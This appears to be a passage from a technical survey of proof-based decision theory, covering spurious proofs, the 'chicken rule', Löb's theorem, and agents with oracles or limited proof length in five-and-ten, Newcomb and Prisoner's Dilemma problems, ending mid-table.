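The idea of searching the world for the agent predates this exchange. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, one version of Dai's AI searches the world program for every call to the AI's decision algorithm with the current input. Dmytry's version covers worlds that contain the agent's code instead of a call to it. The agent looks for its own code in the world's text, replaces each match with the symbol, and then solves the problem without using its code again.

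Matching text finds only exact copies, so it misses A2() and the agent still takes both boxes in U2(). Dmytry suggested that the agent might also run a theorem prover at this stage to find obscured instances of itself.

A commenter on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* worked out an agent of this kind. Its first version replaces the calls to A() with an arbitrary program X, looks for an action p such that no X does better than the program "return p", and then returns p. The commenter hoped that such an agent could prove what it would do without running into contradictions.

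Another reader objected that this fails in the Prisoner's Dilemma against an identical program with a different name. If only A() is replaced, the opponent faces a program that always cooperates or always defects. The agent concludes that the opponent defects against both, so it defects too.

The commenter then added a step in which the agent, before replacing anything, tries to prove A()=A_i() for each program A_i() that the world calls. The agent then replaces every program for which it finds a proof. The proof is immediate if the code is identical, and still feasible after small changes such as renamed variables. The objector agreed that this would work if every step was valid, but thought the instruction to try every program was the most doubtful part.

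In U2(), this agent takes only the opaque box if it can prove A()=A2(). It needs its source code for that proof, so the code is hidden only during the later comparison of actions. The search for copies is open to Löb's theorem, as another worked derivation shows. Let A2() be the one-line program "return 1". The opaque box is then always full, and the best action is to take both boxes for 1,001,000. Let E be the sentence A()=A2():

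| Line | Sentence | What it uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The search for copies finds a proof of E | assumption |
| 2 | The agent replaces both calls and compares W2(1, 1) with W2(2, 2) | line 1, the code of A() |
| 3 | A()=1 | line 2, 1,000,000>1,000 |
| 4 | A2()=1 | the code of A2() |
| 5 | E | lines 3 and 4 |
| 6 | If the search finds a proof of E, then E | lines 1 to 5, dropping the assumption |

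With a long enough search, S proves E and the agent finds the proof. The agent then treats a constant program as a copy of itself, takes one box and gets 1,000 less than it could have. The two outputs are equal, but only because the agent acts on a proof that they are. The same kind of circular reasoning lets Slepnev's two programs cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where it helps both.

Sawin's argument rules out short proofs of the agent's own action, but only for agents that respond to such a proof by finding absurd promises about the other action. It doesn't protect this agent, which the commenter designed to be able to prove its own decision. That ability makes the bad proof of E possible.

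### How much is left after the search

Nesov had considered a construction much like Dmytry's in the comments on the halting oracle post. It replaces the agent with an equivalent program that S can't analyse, and only a stronger system can prove the two equivalent. He soon found it less interesting than he had hoped, because the aim was to work out where the agent is in the world and how the world depends on it. He wrote that "we've already solved the problem" if someone can find every instance of the agent in order to replace it.

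His remark applies to quine-and-replace, though he wasn't answering Dmytry, and the theorem on constants supports it. Once every copy carries the same symbol, the only step left is to evaluate the world program once for each action. Dmytry's proposal protects that step from spurious proofs. But it doesn't make the search for copies any easier, and the "return 1" example shows that this search can also go wrong.

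A commenter in the same discussion suggested ranking the agent's code last among the things it knows instead of hiding it. The agent would start from "A()=a", then add the formal system, "U except for A", and the source code of A(), in that order, discarding anything that leads to a contradiction. Similarly, people who ask what would have happened if Gore had won in 2000 give up the belief that Bush won Florida but keep the arithmetic of the electoral votes.

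Slepnev said the idea of an ordering was new to him, but getting "U except for A" was the hard part. Nobody knew how to factor one program out of another, a problem he considered equivalent to finding everything in the world that correlates with the agent.

With the separate predictor, the utility the agent predicts depends on the order of the statements. Suppose the agent considers action 1 and A2() returns 2. If the code of A2() comes before the statement A()=A2(), the agent keeps the code, discards the statement and predicts a utility of 0. In the opposite order, it discards the code and predicts 1,000,000. The commenter had noticed this and wanted statements that two programs share their code to come before the code of either program. That rule handles exact copies, but for other programs the agent still has to discover the equality first.

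### Small random errors

Dmytry's other suggestion lets the agent keep access to its source code but adds a small random chance of changing its mind. After settling on an action, the agent returns one of the two actions at random with probability ε. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent may be able to prove that it settles on the five, but it still returns action 2 with probability ε/2, and the utility is 10 whenever it does. The expected utility given action 2 is therefore 10, whatever the agent proves about which action it settles on.

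Slepnev pointed out that "A()=a" is then no longer a logical statement with a fixed truth value, so the agent has to compare conditional expected utilities in place of implications. He thought that part was easy to fix. His objection about shared and separate random numbers was harder to meet. With ε at 1%, the version of Newcomb's problem that calls the agent twice gives these expected utilities:

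| Agent settles on | Random numbers in the two calls | Given that the choice is 1 | Given that the choice is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | shared | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | shared | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | separate | 995,000 | 996,000 |
| 2 | separate | 5,000 | 6,000 |

With shared numbers, the agent takes one box, but only because the world program has marked the agent's copies. With separate numbers, taking both boxes is better by 1,000 whatever the agent decides, so it takes both. It does this even in the world where both calls use its name, a case the code-blind checker handles correctly.

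In the halting oracle discussion, a commenter proposed using randomness only in the agent's proofs, not in its actions. The agent reasons about an imagined world in which each agent has an independent probability p of being a different program that acts at random, and works out which outcomes become certain as p approaches 0. For Newcomb's problem, the commenter supposed that the agent had proved it almost always takes both boxes. The commenter then calculated that, given that the agent takes one box, the probability of getting the million is 1−p/2, which approaches 1.

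Slepnev expected that independent replacement wouldn't work, and a direct calculation supports this. In the commenter's main case, the agent goes wrong, the predictor doesn't, and the predictor still pays the million. This assumes the predictor responds to the faulty agent's actual choice, but in Slepnev's program the forecast is a separate call, and if that call hasn't gone wrong it returns 2. Given that the agent takes one box, the probability of the million is therefore p/2, which approaches 0 as p does.

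The commenter ended up close to Slepnev's position, remarking that the proofs fail unless the agent can verify that the two copies are the same. A possible solution was to treat anything that isn't immediately predictable as an "agent". Slepnev wanted a "crisp" solution that didn't rely on the agent's fuzzy judgment, because the aim at that stage was to define optimisation mathematically before trying to build a good optimiser.

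Dmytry replied to Slepnev that every physical agent has slight, uncorrelated randomness in its output, and that a theory unable to handle this was in trouble. Slepnev answered that proof-based agents handle random worlds easily, because the value the algorithm returns is a logical fact that correlates with many physical facts. He doubted that errors alone could get rid of spurious proofs.

The same numbers illustrate his answer. Let A() be the action the program settles on, before any error, and let the world program compute the average payoff with separate 1% errors in the forecast and the choice. If A()=1, the opaque box is worth 995,000 on average, and occasionally taking both boxes by mistake adds 5. If A()=2, the opaque box is worth 5,000 on average and the other box adds 995. The agent can prove "A()=1 implies U()=995,005" and "A()=2 implies U()=5,995" because the forecast and the choice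 both still start from the same A(), so it takes one box.

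## Taking any action the agent can prove it will not take

Hiding the agent's code removes spurious promises, but it also hides any connection between the agent and a predictor with different code. In 2011 Slepnev and Nesov found a rule that lets the agent keep access to its source code. If S proves that the agent won't take some action, the agent takes it. Taking the action would make the proved statement false, so a sound S never proves this about any action.

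*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* gives the agent three steps:

```
def A():
    for each action a:
        if S proves "A()≠a":
            return a
    for each action a:
        find some u such that S proves "A()=a implies U()=u"
        if there is none, give up
    return the a with the largest u
```

The first loop is the *chicken rule*. Slepnev described it as playing chicken with the universe, after the game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Nesov wrote in the comments that he had found the rule that April, in the form "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". When Slepnev later came up with a thought experiment about an oracle, Nesov saw that the rule gave a much neater result there.

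The agent uses a provability oracle to find out what S proves. One reader objected that an oracle for ordinary programs can't answer questions about programs that call the oracle. Slepnev replied that the agent only asks whether a search through the proofs of S would ever find a certain sentence, and that search is an ordinary program. But the sentence mentions A(), which calls the oracle, so S needs some axioms about the oracle. For Newcomb's problem, Slepnev thought it was enough for S to have an axiom that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question.

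Slepnev's agent gives up when S can't prove what utility some action yields. A reader suggested assuming a utility of 0 for such actions. Slepnev agreed that this would work, but he didn't want to call the resulting agent optimal. When S proves a promise for every action, the agent returns the action S proves to be best, which gave Slepnev an exact meaning for "optimal" in a deterministic world.

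### Two lemmas for Newcomb's problem

Slepnev's agent takes only the opaque box when the world program calls A() for both the forecast and the choice. The proof has two lemmas.

*Lemma 1: S proves "A()=1 implies U()=1,000,000" and "A()=2 implies U()=1,000".* The derivations for the 2010 agent apply unchanged, because they use only the code of U().

*Lemma 2: if S is sound, it proves no other utility for either action.* Suppose it did prove another one, say 42 for action 1:

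| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S proves "A()=1 implies U()=42" | assumption |
| 2 | S proves "A()=1 implies U()=1,000,000" | Lemma 1 |
| 3 | S proves "A()≠1" | lines 1 and 2, since U() returns only one number |
| 4 | A() returns an action that S has ruled out | line 3, the chicken rule |
| 5 | S has proved a false sentence | line 4 |

Line 5 is impossible if S is sound, so S has no proof of the rival promise. The same argument works for action 2. The agent therefore finishes the first loop without returning, finds exactly the two promises in Lemma 1, and returns 1.

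S cannot prove "A()≠2", even though the sentence is true and S has the code. If A() were an ordinary program, S could trace its run. But this run includes the oracle answering "no" when the agent asks whether S proves "A()≠1". To verify that answer, S would have to prove that it lacks a proof of something, which amounts to proving its own consistency. In Slepnev's explanation, the oracle puts determinism "just out of the formal system's reach".

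The chicken rule also blocks the derivation that led Benson-Tilsen's agent to take the five. That derivation uses Löb's theorem, which requires the line "if S proves 'A()=1', then A()=1". Under the rule, a proof of "A()=1" yields a proof of "A()≠2", and the agent then takes action 2, unless S has also ruled out action 1. The condition for Löb's theorem therefore no longer holds.

Because S keeps the code of A(), the agent can also handle the separate predictor in U2(), where the agent with the code-blind checker took both boxes. If S proves A()=A2(), it proves promises of 1,000,000 and 1,000, and the proof of Lemma 2 works as before. Slepnev made the same point about any world program that S can prove equivalent to the original one.

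If A2() is the one-line program "return 1", this agent doesn't mistake it for a copy of itself, unlike the agent that searched for copies. If S proved A()=A2(), it would also prove A()=1 and therefore A()≠2, which is impossible if S is sound. S proves that action 2 pays 1,001,000, so the agent takes both boxes.

### Why consistency isn't enough

Slepnev originally wrote in the post that a rival promise would make S inconsistent. A reader pointed out that it would only make S unsound, and Slepnev corrected the text. The difference depends on the order in which the agent checks its actions.

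Suppose the agent checks action 1 first, and the axioms of S describe the oracle fully. If S proves "A()≠1", it can also prove that this proof exists and that the agent therefore returns 1. S then proves both "A()≠1" and "A()=1", so it is inconsistent.

If S proves "A()≠2" instead, and has not also proved "A()≠1", the agent returns 2, so S has proved a falsehood. To reach a contradiction, S would also have to prove "A()=2", which requires proving that the check on action 1 failed. That would amount to proving its own consistency, which S cannot do if it is consistent. S can therefore prove the false statement "A()≠2" and still be consistent.

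One consistent but unsound system is T, which is PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent". T proves that T itself is inconsistent, and therefore that T proves every sentence, including "A()≠1". T therefore proves that the agent's first check succeeds and the agent returns 1, which implies "A()≠2". But because T is consistent, it has no proof of "A()≠1". So the oracle answers "no" for action 1 and "yes" for action 2, and an agent that uses T in Newcomb's problem takes both boxes and gets 1,000.

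Soundness is more than the agent needs. Two commenters worked out that with two actions, the chicken rule never applies if S stays consistent after adding the axiom "S is consistent". T does not meet this condition. With a third action, S would have to stay consistent after adding a stronger axiom, and each further action would require a stronger one still. Soundness is enough for any number of actions.

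### Why S can't prove the second lemma

Lemma 2 implies that S has no proof of "A()=1 implies U()=42". S can't prove that it has no such proof, because that would amount to proving its own consistency. The agent therefore finds the right promises but can't prove that S proves no others.

One reader thought this undermined the result. The argument shows that A()=1, so any system that contains it also proves A()≠2. If the agent used that system as S, it would return 2, so the system would be unsound. Others replied that the argument belongs to a stronger system than the agent's. If S is PA, then set theory, which proves PA sound, can probably express the whole argument. Replacing PA with set theory would create a different agent, and proving what that new agent does requires assuming that set theory is sound.

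### Trying the best outcomes first

Soares and Fallenstein get the same protection without an explicit rule. Their Algorithm 1 takes descriptions of a world and an agent, and returns the action that is supposed to be best for that agent:

```
def UDT(world, agent):
    for each outcome o, from best to worst:
        for each action a:
            if S proves "agent()=a implies world()=o":
                return a
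    return the first action in the list
```

Suppose the agent is this algorithm itself, and S proves "A()≠a". Then S proves every promise about a, including a promise of the best outcome. The algorithm therefore stops during its pass through the best outcome, and returns either a or another action for which S has proved the same promise. If S is sound, the algorithm can't return a, so it returns the other action. That action's promise is true, so the agent gets the best outcome.

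So either the agent gets the best possible outcome, or S doesn't rule out any action and all of S's promises are informative. Soares and Fallenstein attribute this to the consistency of PA. But PA is also sound, and the argument can fail if T replaces PA, for the reason given above.

The five-and-ten problem has an example of each case. If the algorithm considers the five first, it starts by checking whether S proves "A()=1 implies U()=10". Since action 1 pays 5, this sentence is equivalent to "A()≠1". If S proves it, the agent returns 1. Otherwise, the agent checks whether S proves "A()=2 implies U()=10", finds that it does, and returns 2. So "A()≠1" is true exactly when S doesn't prove it. Gödel used a sentence with this property to prove his first incompleteness theorem, and a consistent S can't prove such a sentence. The agent therefore takes the ten, which makes "A()≠1" true but unprovable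 in S.

If the algorithm first checks whether it can get a utility of 10, it immediately finds that it can and returns 2. This is provable in S, so S also proves "A()≠1" and therefore the spurious promise "A()=1 implies U()=10". The promise does no harm, because the agent already gets the best outcome.

An agent that finds every provable promise and takes the action with the best one has the same protection. Slepnev described such an agent as a formula of provability logic in cousin_it (2017), *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, a post readers were already discussing in 2014. He remarked in the comments that this agent no longer had the chicken rule, and that he couldn't remember why they had needed it. Fallenstein answered that the 2011 agent looks for only one utility per action. If that agent stops at a spurious promise of 0, it never finds the better ones, so something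 has to keep the spurious promise from being provable. The chicken rule also works when there is no highest utility to start from.

### A program that always returns Low

Algorithm 1 can go wrong when it evaluates a program other than itself. In Soares and Fallenstein's counterexample, the actions High, Med and Low lead to outcomes of 3, 2 and 1, and the agent being evaluated is a program that always returns Low. The agent's best available action should be High.

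S easily proves that this program doesn't return Med, and therefore proves "A()=Med implies E()=3", where E() is the world program. If the algorithm tries Med before High, it returns Med. If it tries High first, it gives the right answer, but only by luck, since S would have proved that promise whatever utility High gave.

The algorithm is safe when it judges itself because its own output would falsify a proof that it avoids some action. The constant program returns Low whatever is proved about it, so S can prove that it doesn't take the other two actions. Adding an explicit chicken rule to Algorithm 1 wouldn't help, because the judge would then recommend whichever of those two actions it checked first, and the constant program would still return Low.

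Soares and Fallenstein call this failure troubling because they wanted a definition of the best choice for any agent. They doubt that implications from "A()=a" are the right way to express what would have happened.

### Is there any other way to win?

Benson-Tilsen's agent has no explicit chicken rule. It keeps the first provable utility it tries for each action, and as the safe-action rule shows, a bad search order can make it miss the better action. Benson-Tilsen's Corollary 4.6 covers the case where the programmer knows the possible actions and utilities but not which action yields which utility. In that case, the only search orders that guarantee the best action start, for every action, with infinity or with the least number that no possible utility exceeds.

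Starting with promises of infinite utility has the same effect as the chicken rule, because a proof of "A()≠a" would again lead the agent to act on a false promise.

To see why lower starting points fail, suppose utilities can be any whole number, the agent starts with 50 for action 1 and 80 for action 2, and action 2 actually yields 60. If S proves "A()≠1", the agent's value for action 1 stays at 50 and its value for action 2 is either 80 or 60, so it takes action 2. By Löb's theorem, S does prove "A()≠1". This argument doesn't depend on the utility of action 1, so the agent rejects action 1 even if it would yield a million.

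The argument requires a possible utility above 60, which a very short list of utilities may not include. If the only possible utilities are 5 and 10, starting with 10 for action 1 and 5 for action 2 also always gets the best result, because ties go to action 2. The corollary doesn't mention this small exception.

In November 2014 Benson-Tilsen proved a more general uniqueness theorem, which he said made the paper obsolete. It covers agents that can use the oracle's answers in any way they like, on two assumptions:

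- The world is *transparent*: for every action, S proves at least one promise.
- The agent is a *halting agent*: it returns an action for every pattern of answers that the oracle could give in a transparent world.

In such a world, S proves "if I output a, then utility is u" for either exactly one value of u or every value. If an agent finds that S proves this statement for two different values of u, it can conclude that S also proves the agent will not output a.

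Benson-Tilsen shows how to predict what any halting agent does. The procedure first assumes that the oracle answers yes to every question, and finds the action the agent would take. It then changes the answers about that action so that the oracle answers yes only for the action's true utility, and finds the agent's action again. This continues until an action comes up a second time. The agent really takes that action, and the oracle really gives the last set of answers.

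Two agents face the five-and-ten problem. The "cautious" agent counts any action that S has ruled out as worth 0 and takes action 1 in a tie. The other agent follows the chicken rule and checks action 1 first.

| Utilities provable for action 1 | Utilities provable for action 2 | Cautious agent takes | Chicken-rule agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | all | 1 | 1 |
| only 5 | all | 1 | 2 |
| only 5 | only 10 | | 2 |

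The cautious agent repeats itself in the second row, so it takes the five. Because this agent distrusts suspicious promises, S can prove by Löb's theorem that it won't take the ten. The chicken-rule agent repeats itself only when both actions have their true utilities, and it takes the ten.

The procedure never used the number 10 for the cautious agent, so that agent would still take the five if the other bill were worth a million. Any agent that repeats an action too early has the same defect in some world. To get the best result in every world that simply looks up a payoff for each action, a halting agent must therefore respond to each new row by taking an action that S has ruled out, until none are left, and then take the action with the highest utility. This is Slepnev's algorithm, except that the order of the checks may depend on the utilities of the actions already checked.

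Benson-Tilsen didn't know whether the halting assumption was necessary. An agent might run forever on some patterns of answers that never occur, and still do well in every simple world. The transparency assumption matters more in practice, because it excludes most worlds with several agents. If another agent also uses a provability oracle, S often can't prove what that agent will do, because S can't rule out that the oracle answers yes to everything.

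### A chooser that sees neither program

The agent in the uniqueness theorem gets its information from a *consequences oracle*, which answers only one kind of question. The agent supplies an action a and a utility u, and the oracle answers yes if S proves "A()=a implies U()=u" and no otherwise.

This splits the agent's work between a prover and a chooser. The prover uses the definitions of A() and U(), which it obtains by quining. The chooser receives only a table of yes-or-no results. Its code can be the same few lines for every world, and it doesn't need to process A(), U() or any proof.

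Dmytry's proposal hides the agent's code from the prover, so the prover can't prove that a separate predictor agrees with the agent. With a consequences oracle, the prover can still find a proof of A()=A2(), and the chooser receives the resulting promises. The definition of A() includes the chooser's code, so the prover can reason about how the chooser will respond. The cautious agent fails for this reason, even though its chooser has no access to any code.

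*From halting oracles to modal logic* makes a similar distinction. Fallenstein's world program may run the agent and use the result, but the agent is not allowed to run the world program, even if it has the source code, and can only check what S proves.

Benson-Tilsen had another reason for not giving the chooser the code. Suppose two agents use the same decision procedure, and the first considers what that procedure should do in general. It might conclude that any agent in the second one's position should immediately donate all its resources to the first. Benson-Tilsen calls such an agent delusional. If the chooser is given only the utilities that follow from its own actions, it can't reason this way.

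### Objections to the rule

Benson-Tilsen objects that the agent seems to be "deliberately sabotaging its own self-knowledge". *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (Vladimir_Nesov, 2012) answers part of this objection. It compares the rule to the proof that no program solves the halting problem, in which a program looks up a prediction of its own behaviour and does the opposite. The rule blocks unconditional predictions such as "A()=C", where C means cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It can leave conditional ones such as "A()=C implies A2()=C" provable, and the agent needs these to cooperate. Nesov suggested in the comments that an agent may gain control over an event by making it unpredictable on its own but predictable given the agent's decision.

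This seems right for a single choice, but an agent that has to plan today around what it will do tomorrow might want the unconditional prediction. The uniqueness theorem is the stronger reply, because under its assumptions any agent that avoids the sabotage does badly in some simple world.

Benson-Tilsen also asks whether the agent would delete the rule if it could edit its own code, and leaves the question open. The theorem gives a reason to keep the rule in code that must work in worlds nobody has seen yet, but not in an agent that already knows its world and is sure of its choice. Such an agent also can't prove the rule is harmless, because S can't prove its own soundness.

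A commenter on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* proposed dropping the rule and having the agent choose the action with the highest utility among those that S doesn't rule out. Nesov objected that such an agent might do something just because S proves that it will, regardless of the consequences. He called this fatalist decision-making.

Löb's theorem makes the problem worse, because it implies that the agent always takes its fallback action, regardless of the utility of any action. The agent needs a fallback action d in case S rules out every action. If S proves "A()=d", then S rules out every other action, so the agent returns d, either as the only candidate left or as the fallback. S can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem S proves "A()=d", and the agent returns d.

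The rule can also cause trouble between agents that are almost identical. Slepnev's post doesn't specify the order of the checks, which makes no difference against an exact copy. In 2013 a LessWrong contributor considered a Prisoner's Dilemma between two agents that differ only in this order: one first checks whether S rules out defecting, and the other first checks whether S rules out cooperating.

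Suppose we add the false axiom "S is inconsistent" to S. In the enlarged system every first check succeeds, so the first agent defects and the second cooperates. With the payoffs used earlier, they get 3 and 0. The enlarged system is consistent if S is, so S can't disprove these results. The only promise S could prove about the first agent defecting is therefore 3, and the only one about the second agent cooperating is 0. The second agent won't cooperate for a promise of 0, because defecting always gives it at least 1. A promise of 3 to the first agent would then be false, because that agent would act on it and not get 3. S therefore proves no promise about the first agent defecting, and the first agent gives up, whereas two exact copies would have cooperated.

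*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* raises a different objection, based on facts correlated with the choice. In its example, an agent always pictures a number just before choosing it, and brain scans show that it will picture 5. If it chose 10, it would picture 10, so assuming that it chooses 10 contradicts the scans. Any utility then follows from the contradiction, even though nobody first proved which number the agent would choose. The post gives a second version with a perfect predictor in place of the mental image.

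This objection doesn't work against the oracle agent. If S proves that the agent pictures only 5, and that choosing 10 would mean picturing 10, then S also proves that the agent doesn't choose 10. The oracle finds that proof however S arrives at it, and the agent then chooses 10. So S's axioms can't have included accurate brain scans. The objection is stronger against an agent with a limited proof search, which might find the absurd promise but miss the short step to "A()≠10".

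The post also calls the rule a hack that avoids one contradiction without defining what would have happened. This criticism is harder to answer, because Fallenstein built a world in which every promise is informative by the usual test and an agent of this kind still makes the worse choice.

### Probabilities

The rule doesn't carry over easily to agents that reason with probabilities, for example over complete theories of the world. As in the five-and-ten problem, such an agent has to divide 0 by 0 when it judges an action it is certain not to take.

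The obvious counterpart to the chicken rule is to take any action with probability 0. Benson-Tilsen warns that this rule might only raise the probability to an infinitesimal, a quantity smaller than every positive real number, in a framework by Paul Christiano and others for assigning probabilities to logical theories. Soares and Fallenstein don't know which laws of logic the agent should imagine breaking when it considers an action of probability 0, and aren't sure that the question has a good answer.

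Later work has tried random exploration. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* considers agents built on logical inductors, algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical sentences and improve them over time. These agents take every action with some small probability. The post describes the chicken rule as the same fix for proof-based agents. According to *Musings on Exploration*, both are meant to stop bad guesses about an untaken action from lasting forever.

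An agent with a sound S never has to carry out the chicken rule, because the rule works by making certain proofs impossible, whereas an exploring agent does sometimes take bad actions. The exploring agent also learns only what happens when it explores, which can mislead it if a predictor can't tell when the agent will explore.

### The rule again in 2023

In 2023 another LessWrong writer independently came up with the rule as a way for an agent to threaten to do the impossible. The writer also offered a tongue-in-cheek version for people, who would consider each option in turn and immediately do anything they concluded they definitely wouldn't do. Someone deciding how to enjoy a park would have to jump into the lake if they concluded that they definitely wouldn't.

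Nesov commented that the idea was already known as the chicken rule, and that people had used it in 2011 to deal with spurious promises in proof-based agents. He added that the formulation in provability logic doesn't need the rule, and that the result holds without an oracle if you use a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. The writer credited the earlier work but left the post up. The post's agent searches through proofs in order of length, and the writer had always thought that giving a program an oracle was a bit like cheating.

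## Agents and predictors with limited proof length

An agent without an oracle has to stop searching at some point, so its choice can depend on how long the proofs are as well as on which proofs exist. The post in which cousin_it (Slepnev) described the malicious proof searcher ends with a warning that an agent can go wrong in a similar way by accident. The example adds a long computation to the five-and-ten world, just before the payoff of 10:

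```
def U():
    if A() == 1:
        return 5
    run a long and complicated computation
    return 10
```

Taking the ten is still the better choice. But a proof in S of "A()=2 implies U()=10" now has to show that the computation finishes, and if there is no shortcut, it has to follow the computation step by step. A spurious proof that taking the five is best stays about as short as before, because it doesn't involve the long branch.

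A programmer might sensibly make the agent start with the actions that are likely to have short proofs. Here that could cost the agent $5. Slepnev adds that if the long branch returns 0 instead of 10, the same spurious proof may lead the agent to take the $5, which is now the right choice. So an agent can get the best available payoff for a bad reason, and we can't detect this from the payoff alone.

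### A limit that depends on the proofs found

The 2010 agent stopped at a length that the programmer had fixed in advance. In *A model of UDT without proof limits*, Slepnev has the agent work out the limit for itself:

```
def A():
    # step 1
    search for proofs of "A()=a implies U()=u"
        until there is one for each action a
    L = the length of the longest proof found
    # step 2
    search all proofs in S shorter than 10^L:
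        if one of them proves "A()≠a" for some action a:
            return a
    # step 3
    return the action with the largest utility from step 1
```

Step 2 is the chicken rule without an oracle, restricted to proofs shorter than 10^L. Slepnev writes the limit as f(L), where f can be any function that grows fast enough, and gives 10^L as an example.

In the original five-and-ten world, without the long computation, this agent takes the ten if S is sound. The argument runs as follows:

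1. Suppose step 1 finds a spurious proof of "A()=2 implies U()=0". Its length is at most L.
2. A proof has to state what it proves, and this one is about U(). L is therefore probably larger than the length of U()'s source code.
3. The intended proof of "A()=2 implies U()=10" takes only a few lines about that code, so it is much shorter than 10^L.
4. U() can't return both 0 and 10. Joining the two proofs therefore gives a proof of "A()≠2", which is also much shorter than 10^L.
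5. Step 2 finds this proof, or else a proof of "A()≠1", and the agent returns an action that S has proved it won't take. A sound S can't have proved that.

So the agent finds only the intended promises in step 1, finds nothing in step 2, and returns 2. If the spurious proof had 1,000 symbols and the intended one 3,000, the combined proof would have a little over 4,000, far below step 2's search limit of at least 10^1000. Slepnev expected the same reasoning to work for Newcomb's problem and the symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma.

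Step 2 rules out short proofs of spurious promises just by being in the agent's code. If S had a short proof of "A()≠a", the agent would return a and make the statement false, so a sound S has no such proof. Spurious promises can therefore only have long proofs. S can still prove "A()≠1" by tracing the agent's run, but that proof is too long for the search to find. This explanation came in reply to a reader who thought that the step only checked whether proofs were correct and did nothing useful when it found a problem.

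### Why the limit grows so fast

Shortly before Slepnev's post, Vladimir_Nesov described a version in which the programmer must know in advance a bound L on the length of the intended proofs. The agent first searches proofs of length up to slightly more than 2L for predictions of its own action, and does the opposite of any prediction it finds. Two conflicting promises with proofs of length at most L would produce such a prediction, so a sound S can't prove both that briefly.

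A commenter pointed out that this could be circular, because the limit is part of the agent's code. Raising it could lengthen the proofs about the agent, which would then require a higher limit. Nesov agreed that this could happen and said that the method needs a bound on L that still holds after the programmer has raised the limit. Slepnev's algorithm avoids guessing at L, because the agent measures L after finding the proofs.

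Another reader asked whether L+1 would work as well as 10^L, since the agent never acts on a promise whose proof is longer than L. One reply was that two rival promises might then have proofs of length L and L+10, and that such a small difference is a poor reason to trust the promise with the shorter proof. Another reply agreed that L+1 should work in practice, and said the faster growth was mainly for "psychological reassurance" and to make the agent easier to reason about.

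The second reason matters more than the reply suggests. With L+1, the five-step argument fails at step 4, because a proof that joins two others is longer than either. L+1 excludes only spurious proofs that establish "A()≠2" as a step toward the bad promise. Nobody in the thread showed that all spurious proofs do this.

### Where the protection ends

The argument also fails if the intended proof is longer than 10^L. A spurious proof could then be the longest one found in step 1, and step 2 would stop before reaching the proof that conflicts with it. Slepnev says the algorithm fails on problems where spurious proofs are exponentially shorter than intended ones. With a faster-growing f, the gap has to be larger for the algorithm to fail. He thought someone could probably construct such a world, but he hadn't found one.

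The long computation suggests a way to try, but it would have to be very hard to reason about as well as slow. A loop that counts to 10^(10^1000) would never finish in practice, but S can prove by induction, in fairly few lines, that it ends. The designer would also need a short spurious proof that this particular agent finds first, and a long branch doesn't by itself guarantee that one exists.

The result can therefore change when someone rewrites the world program, even if the new program returns the same value. Slepnev accepts this, and he is right to. U() has no inputs, so two world programs are equivalent whenever they return the same number. If the agent takes the ten, the five-and-ten world is equivalent to this one:

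```
def U():
    return 10
```

In the new world, both actions have a promise of 10, and the agent has no reason to prefer either. A decision method that treated equivalent world programs alike would have to ignore the difference between the two bills. The agent depends on how the world program's text connects the action to the utility, and rewriting the program can obscure or remove that connection.

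### Agent simulates predictor

Searching for longer proofs can also hurt the agent. In April 2010 Gary Drescher proposed a version of Newcomb's problem called "Agent simulates predictor", in which an agent with a lot of computing power does worse than one with less. He distilled it from Prisoner's Dilemma cases that Wei Dai and others had discussed. Slepnev published it in *Example decision theory problem* (2011).

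The predictor has little computing power but can reason about the agent in general terms, while the agent has enough computing power to simulate the predictor in full. Drescher writes that such an agent "does not regard the prediction outcome as contingent on the agent's computation". It works out what is in the opaque box and treats that as settled.

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* (2015) gives an exact version. The predictor, P(), searches for proofs in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, but only up to length N:

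```
def P():
    for each text of length at most N:
        if it is a proof in ZFC of "A()=1":
            return 1
        if it is a proof in ZFC of "A()=2":
            return 2
    return 2

def U():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 1000000 if P() == 1 else 0
    return box2 + (box1 if A() == 2 else 0)
```

The last line of P() specifies what the predictor does if it finds no proof. The 2011 statement of the problem left this out, and one commenter called the problem underspecified for that reason.

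The agent searches proofs in PA with no length limit, so it needs an oracle. It goes through the possible utilities from best to worst:

```
def A():
    for u in 1001000, 1000000, 1000, 0:
        for each action a:
            if PA proves "A()=a implies U()=u":
                return a
    return 2
```

The predictor has stronger axioms, since ZFC proves that PA is sound and PA doesn't. The agent has the longer search. P() always finishes, so PA can trace its run and prove what it returns, however large N is. There are two cases:

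| P() returns | PA proves for action 1 | PA proves for action 2 | A() returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1,000 | 2 |

In the top row, the agent first tries a utility of 1,001,000 and finds a proof that action 2 yields it. In the bottom row, it finds no proof for the two highest utilities. Given the contents of the box, such a proof would imply that the agent doesn't take the action it was about, but the agent would take that action on finding the proof. The agent then tries 1,000 and finds a proof for action 2, so it takes both boxes in both rows.

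This whole argument can be formalized in ZFC, including the step that relies on the soundness of PA. The proof is short because it covers both cases without working out which one holds. So if N is large enough, P() finds a proof of "A()=2" and leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets 1,000.

A one-line program that always returns 1 would get 1,000,000 in this world, because ZFC has a short proof of what it returns. The agent with the unlimited search has the same two promises as the checker that couldn't see the agent's code, for a similar reason. Once it has proved what P() returns, taking both boxes is the dominant choice.

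A comment on the 2015 post points out that PA can't prove the predictor's system consistent, so one could argue that taking both boxes is right for this agent. The comment still calls the result worrisome. PA proves "if I output 1, then utility is 0" but doesn't prove "if I output 1, then utility is 1,000,000". If PA proved both, the conflict would at least be a sign that these promises can't guide the choice.

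### Trusting the forecast instead of computing it

The post also swaps the two searches. Now the predictor searches all proofs in PA, and the agent searches proofs in ZFC up to length N. The agent can't trace the predictor's search, which has no limit, but it can prove that the forecast will be correct:

| Line | ZFC proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If PA proves "A()=1", then A()=1 | PA is sound |
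| 2 | If A()=1, then PA proves "A()=1" | A() halts, so PA can trace its run |
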